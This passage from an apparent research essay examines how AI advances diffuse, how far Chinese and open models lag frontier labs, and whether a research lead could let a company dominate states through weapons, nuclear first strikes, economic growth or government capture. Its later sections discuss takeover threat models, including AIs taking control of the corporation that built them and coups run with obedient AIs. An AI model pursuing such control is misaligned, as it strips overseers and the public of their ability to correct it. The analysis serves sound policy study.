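| Staff moves | Methods, including know-how nobody wrote down | Compute, and time to rebuild the system |
| Theft | A method or a finished model, depending on what the thief takes | Chips to run a stolen model |
| Training on a rival's outputs (distillation) | Some of a finished model's abilities | Access to the rival's model, and a good model of its own |
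| Released weights | A finished model | Chips to run it, and the method if it wants to train a better one |
| Independent rediscovery | At most, the knowledge that something works | The method |

Publication helps the leader as well as its rivals. Epoch AI notes that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature. Some published methods, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so the same paper can help the leader more than its rivals.

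Researchers also carry ideas in both directions when they change jobs. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that confidentiality agreements can protect a particular secret but not the general skill a researcher acquires at work. Pay affects where researchers take that skill. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers who change jobs probably spread methods quickly among American companies and more slowly to China.

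Abiri's examples of lost secrets include both methods and finished models. A breach at OpenAI in 2023 exposed details of how the company develops AI, while the leak of Meta's LLaMA model that year gave outsiders a working model they could modify. Thefts can go unnoticed, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common theft is.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on answers from a stronger one. The developer copies some of the stronger model's abilities without learning how it was built. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Smaller copies perform worse. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of scientific knowledge, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored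 33.8 percent. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but not ten. The follower still has to do its own trial-and-error training for much of what produces good reasoning.

Training AI on the outputs of American models seems to be widespread in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026).

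When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can immediately use its full capabilities. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. But the weights don't include the training method, and the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Open releases therefore mostly spread the work of followers, which the leaders can study too.

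Rivals can rediscover an advance quickly even when they know little more than that it works. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories released their own within months, some using much less training compute.

### How far behind are the rivals?

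The next table compares lags from Epoch AI, including recent ones in its *Open-weight models*, with two government measurements. One is from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. The other is from CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models. The comparisons overlap because many of the best open models are Chinese.

| Comparison | Ability tested | Lag in months | Date | Measured by |
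|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones | General | 4, or 6 on a stricter test | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed ones | Cyber | 4–7 | July 2026 | AISI |
| Open models behind closed ones | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed ones | Cyber | 6–7 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American ones | General | 7 on average, range 4–14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
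| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | General | About 8 | April 2026 | CAISI |

On a single index, open models lag closed ones by four, six or almost seven months, depending on the method. For its general figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rises to six if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than that of the closed model it is catching up with. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the average gap of 8 points is almost seven months of progress.

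AISI compared models on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. The scores of GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model that attacked Firefox, were closest to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier.

By Epoch AI's measure, the general lag for open models grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. But the cyber lag measured by AISI shrank, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's October figure of 6–7 months comes from a different index, so it doesn't show that the cyber lag has grown again.

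Other analysts express the gap between America and China as a percentage of test scores. On the measure Abiri takes from Stanford's AI Index, the gap fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives 2.7 percent from the next year's index, so the narrowing seems to have stopped for a while. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. These percentages don't convert directly into months, because a 3 percent gap could take weeks to close on one test and a year on another.

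A model can also be close to the frontier in general but far behind in a dangerous speciality. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a popular leaderboard, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

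Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this release with Dario Amodei's estimate ten weeks earlier that China was six to 12 months behind. But Amodei was talking about the most dangerous cyber capabilities, where Kimi K3 did much worse. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

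Distillation might explain the difference. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a company that trained its model on their answers would copy less of this skill.

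The top American companies are much closer to one another. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best model scored 155.9 on February 5, 2026, and Anthropic's scored 155.3. Google went ahead with 156.6 two weeks later, and OpenAI retook first place with 157.7 two weeks after that. By late April, OpenAI had reached 159.4, which put it about 2.3 months of progress ahead of Google, 2.7 ahead of Anthropic and 3.6 ahead of Meta. OpenAI's margin over Anthropic had grown since February, but the uncertainty range for each score is about ten points wide, so the change could easily be noise.

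Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower will need the same amount of time to reach the leader's current level only if both progress at the same pace. If a Chinese developer is level with the American frontier of six months ago but progresses half as fast, it will need a year to reach today's frontier.

### An algorithm found twice

In October 2026, internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The best known of these problems, 3-SAT, is to determine whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2^n attempts. Under the hypothesis, the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c greater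 than zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so no such constant exists.

Anthropic's model found the core of this algorithm on October 16, without human input. OpenAI released its own refutation on October 26. The ten-day gap doesn't measure Anthropic's lead, because October 26 is only the publication date. OpenAI's model could have found its proof before or after October 16.

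The coincidence is still some evidence against a large gap in this kind of reasoning. If one company had been a year ahead and had been trying its models on famous problems all along, it should have solved this one long before the other. But the two results show only that both models were good enough to solve this problem, and one may still be better overall. A proper comparison would include the problems that only one of the models could solve and the compute each company used.

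The episode also shows a limit to hoarding. Even with perfect security, Anthropic could have kept the algorithm to itself for ten days at most. After OpenAI's release, the method spread quickly. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Secrets about how to train AI may last longer, because a rival doesn't know which questions a company's private experiments have answered. By contrast, everyone in theoretical computer science knew that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was important, so both companies had a reason to try it.

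### Could tighter controls secure a lead of one to two years?

Abiri argues that AI leads last for months, not years, and that governments shouldn't give up safety rules to get one. In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic wants governments to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI.

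Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8 at its release, and the proposed controls would make it harder for Moonshot to build another such competitor. Kokotajlo listed lobbying for rules that hold back rivals as one way a leader can lengthen its lead. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic again urged tighter export controls in July, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. The company may be right, but it gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months.

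The two papers agree that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones. Abiri's best evidence is that they did so when the United States already had about ten times as much AI compute as China. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would raise that to about 11 times as much. It isn't obvious why this would produce a long lead when a tenfold advantage didn't.

Anthropic answers that China's developers made up for their shortage of chips by renting and smuggling American ones and by distilling American models. If so, Abiri could be right about leads while those routes are open, and Anthropic could be right about leads once they are closed. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation among the affected firms. But chip companies' research spending is weak evidence of whether an AI developer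 with fewer chips can keep up.

Much depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities Chinese developers built on their own from those they gained through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in their work. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a great deal and is relatively easy to stop.

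An early test of whether restrictions slow Chinese companies began in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards against distillation, and a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad from November 19. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that Z.AI had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards. The chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas compute.

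If Chinese progress fell to half the American pace, a seven-month lag would grow by half a month every month, reaching 12 months in September 2027 and 24 months in September 2029. Only the lower end of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months would be realistic by 2028. Even this calculation may overstate the lag, because a developer that releases models half as often may improve them more each time.

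Z.AI has also started to adapt. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, the company released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three to four times its size. Abiri would expect this kind of response, but so far the evidence for the model's performance is the company's own claim.

Even if the United States led China by two years, American companies would share that lead, and methods would still spread between them as staff changed jobs and researchers rediscovered each other's results. The policies Anthropic proposes could therefore make a decisive advantage more likely for the United States without making one more likely for a company with 30 percent of the research.

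### What unreleased models hide

Lags measured from public data probably understate the real ones. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also treats the agents that companies use internally as the real frontier.

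If both companies develop and hold back models, the real lag is

public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release.

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Claude Fable 114 days after it finished training the underlying Mythos model, assuming that training ended in mid-February. Adding that delay to Epoch AI's four-month lag gives a total lag of 7.7 months if the follower releases its models immediately, or 6.7 months if it waits a month.

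The correction matters less between OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies hold models back. If their delays are equal, the lag between their public releases matches the lag between their private models. If one waits three months longer than the other, it could be ahead in private while appearing level or behind in public. Long delays go back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI released 218 days after it finished training.

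Withholding a model also slows the spread of a leader's advances, because rivals can't train their own models on its answers. They may still learn the leader's methods from departing staff or by theft.

### Would diffusion speed up along with research?

Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up less than research in a takeoff, while Davidson saw no reason why copying should fall behind. Cloutier and colleagues provide some recent evidence by dividing language models into three eras and measuring how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1. In the agentic era, which began in late 2025, they took 4.8 months, or six if OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is the starting point.

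The catch-up time has been described as halving with each era, which is slightly too strong for these figures. More importantly, leading closed models also began to come out more often, with the average time between releases falling from 120 days in the reasoning era to 51 days in the agentic era. So although open models took less time to catch up, they went from being about 2.2 releases behind to 2.9, or 3.6 with the later starting point. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation, but more frequent releases may each contain less progress.

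Each route would probably respond differently to faster research. If research became ten times as fast, people still couldn't change jobs ten times as often, and they would still need time to rebuild what they know. A thief who gets a finished model can use it as soon as there are chips to run it, so theft could keep up as long as companies' security doesn't improve. AI could help rivals reconstruct a published or half-understood method much faster, but they would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months, to use Epoch AI's example. In that time, the leader could make 30 months' worth of progress at today's pace, unless it also had to wait for long training runs.

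Rediscovery could speed up the most, because it depends on how good the rivals' own AI is. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to gain more from automated research, since they can run more copies of the best models. That could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stays the same. But Chinese developers are also trying to automate their research. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, said in March that her field had begun to see a workable path to models that improve themselves (Chow 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). If rivals automate their research only a few months after the leader, they will also rediscover its secrets faster.

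## Whether a research lead gives a company power over states

A company that stayed far ahead of its rivals in research would still face governments, which have courts, police and armies, and in nine cases nuclear weapons. There are three main ideas about how it could prevail over them. It could build weapons that no state can resist, outgrow the rest of the world economy, or gain control of a government from within.

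People who expect the first developer of very advanced AI to dominate usually have weapons in mind. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". The winner could then make its lead permanent by forcing every other AI programme to stop. Aschenbrenner hopes for a milder outcome: the United States gets so far ahead that China accepts limits on its AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

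The leader in these scenarios is a superpower, which, unlike a company, has armed forces ready to use whatever its AI invents. Even a state might struggle to turn a lead in AI into military dominance quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who reached that view by studying earlier general-purpose technologies. They argue that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and robotics may be advancing too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon.

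### How much power would be enough?

Kokotajlo's 30 percent is a share of research, but others have proposed thresholds for power itself. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested an upper limit, that more than half of world output would be enough to win by military force.

Nuclear weapons make it doubtful that a research lead would give a company power over states. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in March 2026 that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States therefore has about 94 percent of the two countries' combined output, but it can't dictate to Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, a gap ten times larger than the income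 gap Sytsma focused on, yet the two countries can do little to coerce North Korea.

In *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, Rasler and Thompson use a similar threshold for sea power, calling a state a "world power" if it has at least half of the world's long-range naval strength. The rule comes from earlier work by George Modelski and Thompson, who measured naval strength by counting armed sailing ships for the earliest period, and aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and their warheads for the latest. Since 1494, only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have qualified. None of them ruled the world, and their periods of clear leadership lasted 24 to 35 years each. The threshold is also a definition, so it doesn't show how much naval strength a state needs to dominate others.

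Rasler and Thompson give Kokotajlo some support, because they trace naval leadership to an earlier lead in new industries or trade. But in their history of Europe, no state has controlled the continent for long, because sea powers to the west and land powers to the east brought in outside resources to stop each one that tried. Kokotajlo pointed out in 2019 that countries don't normally join forces against the strongest one. However, they have repeatedly done so when a strong one was trying to conquer its neighbours.

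### Four years as the only nuclear power

The American nuclear monopoly may be a better guide than naval strength to a technology that makes older weapons obsolete. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the monopoly from the first American test on July 16, 1945, to a Soviet test on August 29, 1949. The United States didn't take over the world during those four years, even though no other country had nuclear weapons.

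One reason is that the United States had very few atomic bombs. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) gives an estimate that it would have taken about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. The American armed forces lacked the components to make that many, and they lacked teams to assemble the few they had. Military planners also expected that, unless the United States hit back hard with atomic bombs, a Soviet invasion would reach the Rhine within a day and soon overrun the continent, except for Scandinavia. On this account, having a decisive technology did not give the United States a decisive advantage.

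Others think the United States did have the advantage but judged that using it would do too much harm. A reader's 2020 summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the harmful moral, economic, political and human consequences of starting a nuclear war. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought the United States could probably have prevented the Soviet Union from developing a bomb but didn't use its advantage.

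American leaders also had scruples about attacking first. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread, but its advocates were often cryptic about it because it went against a powerful ideal of never striking first. According to Winter-Levy, leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack.

If restraint was the reason, the case doesn't count against Kokotajlo's conjecture, which requires only that a company be able to take over the world. If the reason was a shortage of bombs, the case shows how a country can alone have a revolutionary technology and still lack the power to dominate. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a country determined to exploit its monopoly would probably have built bombs faster.

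An AI company would escape part of the shortage, because it could copy a cyberweapon onto as many computers as it liked without assembly teams. But it would have less time to manufacture anything physical than the United States had. If research went ten times as fast and factories didn't speed up, a lead worth four years of progress would last only about five months.

Leaders who would never order a nuclear strike might still order a cyberattack to disable an opponent's weapons, because it could kill far fewer people than atomic bombing.

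### Why a first strike needs near certainty

Today, a would-be conqueror also faces countries that can retaliate. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former technology official at the White House, argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that the threat of retaliation limits what any state can do with a lead in AI. An attacker could remove an opponent's ability to retaliate by destroying all the opponent's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building defences that stop the surviving missiles.

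Submarines are especially hard to find because the search area is tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar is of little use underwater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones, but the defender could jam the sensors or play submarine recordings underwater. An attacker would have to find every submarine, since each can carry as many as 200 warheads.

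Suppose an opponent has 10 submarines at sea and 100 missile launchers on trucks, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of them. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying every submarine, but only a 33 percent chance of destroying all 110 targets. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one. If failures tend to happen together, the chance of destroying every target is higher, but a failure could leave the opponent with dozens of weapons instead of one or two.

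The attacker also can't measure these success rates in advance, because it can't rehearse a strike on every submarine. Testing malware on an opponent's real command network might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to use a simulation, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system. Lalwani doubted that a president would start a nuclear war because an AI claimed to know where all of China's weapons were.

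Even destroying the command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Dead Hand, designed to trigger retaliation automatically if its data indicated that the country's leadership was gone.

Some strategists don't think an attacker needs near certainty. They argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so AI that let the leader destroy most of an opponent's arsenal would make its threats more credible. Winter-Levy said this approach, known as damage limitation, has long been American policy, although most academics believe that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be devastating. More credible threats could win the leader concessions in a crisis, but that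 is far less than world domination.

### Could a large enough lead overcome deterrence?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledged that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. The outcome would depend on whether AI gave the leader new military abilities faster than other states could adapt. A country that is behind in AI can still use simple countermeasures, such as hiding launchers under netting or building decoys.

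*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead could make these countermeasures unaffordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can easily overwhelm the defender. If AI cuts the leader's cost per interceptor to $100,000 while its opponent still pays $1 million per missile, the defender has the advantage. The leader could put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit and search for submarines with radar satellites, laser satellites and underwater drones.

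More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller nuclear warheads. Pimpale thinks a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would weaken one of the moral objections that restrained the United States in the 1940s.

However, the interceptor example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious. Production, including materials and components, accounts for 31 to 51 percent of spending at the two rocket companies Pimpale examined. If research and administration cost nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three, so reaching a factor of ten would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects production costs to fall somewhat, because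 much of the price of components pays for design and testing.

Rivals would also see the satellites and interceptors being built. They could build more missiles, sabotage the leader's AI or try to negotiate a treaty, although the leader would have little reason to sign one. An advance in analysing intelligence would be harder to notice, because the leader could apply it to data it already collects. Winter-Levy thought this could open a larger window for an attack than a visible military build-up would.

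A takeoff fast enough to produce such a gap creates another problem for the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an organisation has a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and that very fast development makes losing control more likely. A company also has no nuclear weapons with which to carry out Pimpale's first strike, so it would need either a government's help or a non-nuclear way to disarm nuclear powers.

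### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Tom Davidson describes a way to gain power over states without attacking them. If AI and robots can do all the work, a larger economy can build more of them and may therefore grow faster than a smaller one. The leader needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and form the larger economy.

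Davidson illustrates this with the formula

output at time t = Y/(1 − kYt),

where Y is output at the start and k is a constant. The next table applies it to a leader and a single bloc containing everyone else, which neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

| Leader's share at the start | Growth in its economy before it has 90% of world output | Growth before it has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 196 times | 2,400 times |
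| 60% | 16 times | 196 times |
| 70% | 6 times | 74 times |

A bare majority is therefore enough only if growth continues for a very long time. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 percent. The arithmetic works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which is now about one to three. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to the rest of world output would have to rise about 1,800-fold for the company to reach half.

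Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. AI is most useful when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. An American company might sell AI that tells German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots could then build the next generation of robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that American companies badly want to make.

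A single company could coordinate its sales more easily. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world but finds the idea surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all of the world's capacity for intellectual work, after adjusting for quality. It would still need factories, machines and other physical capital, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth.

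If the company acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and used it to build more, nine doublings would bring the total to $512 trillion. Davidson generously gives the company nine months before a rival catches up, so its capital would have to double every month. He originally expected capital to double in about a year soon after AI matched human abilities, so nine doublings would take about nine years. He later became more optimistic about the company's chances, because a software intelligence explosion might give it much better AI to start with. Even so, the calculation assumes that everyone else's capital stays the same.

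One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. A company is in a weaker position than a small nation, because its own government can impose such an embargo.

If a leader got far ahead, it might make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that secured 90 percent of the solar system's resources would keep that share even after others copied its technology. Davidson is unsure whether a leader could take more than its existing share.

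### Taking over a government from within

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo described a corporation taking over the American government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery" rather than by fighting the United States. He also usually imagined that AIs the corporation had built or bought had already taken control of it. In that case, the company's managers would not have the decisive advantage.

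A company taking this route needs only enough influence over the people who command an army, not a lead over the army itself. That makes it the easiest route to begin, but nobody has worked out how much better the company's AI would have to be. Davidson suggests that a company with a monopoly would lobby hard, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government depend on its services. He also considers a coup in which a small group uses obedient AIs to run the government and the economy. Such a group would need far less cooperation from officials and workers than past coup leaders did.

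In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores a scenario in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very serious outcome.

Judges, legislators, rival companies and the company's own staff could all stop a takeover. The people attempting it would also have to worry about one another. The reader's summary of *Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's warning that a smaller group of insiders might overthrow the rest. Davidson raises the same problem for countries that join together to outgrow everyone else. If 51 people out of 100 can exclude the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. AIs that obeyed a single person would remove much of this protection, because that person would need fewer human allies.

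Even a successful takeover would give the company control of only one state. A company that controlled the American government could shut down its domestic rivals, tax the whole country and use the armed forces. It would then be in the position of a major power pulling ahead of the others, which Christiano thought could plausibly lead to a decisive advantage. But Russia and China would still have nuclear weapons, and the company would have to overcome those weapons or outgrow both countries.

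### Would the government notice in time?

Until a company controls its government, the government has enormous power over it. The government can tax the company's profits, restrict its sales, cut off electricity to its data centres or seize them. Davidson expects the government to have very strong national security reasons to intervene, since the company could turn its growing industrial strength into military strength. But seizing the company would also give the government the company's AI, so the state might become dominant instead.

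Foreign governments have fewer options, mainly theft, sabotage and military attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Attacking the company's data centres could start a war. It would also probably only delay the company, because better algorithms and chips would eventually allow the same progress with smaller or more scattered facilities.

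How much warning a government gets depends on what the company is doing. Nobody could hide an attempt to build more factories than the rest of the world combined. But if the company's physical capital doubled every month from $1 trillion, it would have 4 percent as much as everyone else combined after four months and 64 percent after eight. A government that waited until the company looked like a serious competitor might have a few months left to act. If the capital doubled once a year, the government would have several years.

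A lead in research is easier to hide. Almost four months passed between when METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold and when the public learned that it might have. The plan in *AI 2040* is meant to make such delays less likely between countries. Lawfare describes it as calling for the United States and China to be extremely open about their AI research. Such an agreement could also show each government what its own companies were doing.

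Political influence may be the hardest danger to recognise, because companies routinely and legally lobby governments. Officials would have to decide when ordinary lobbying had become an attempt to take control, and by then they might depend on the company's AI to investigate it.
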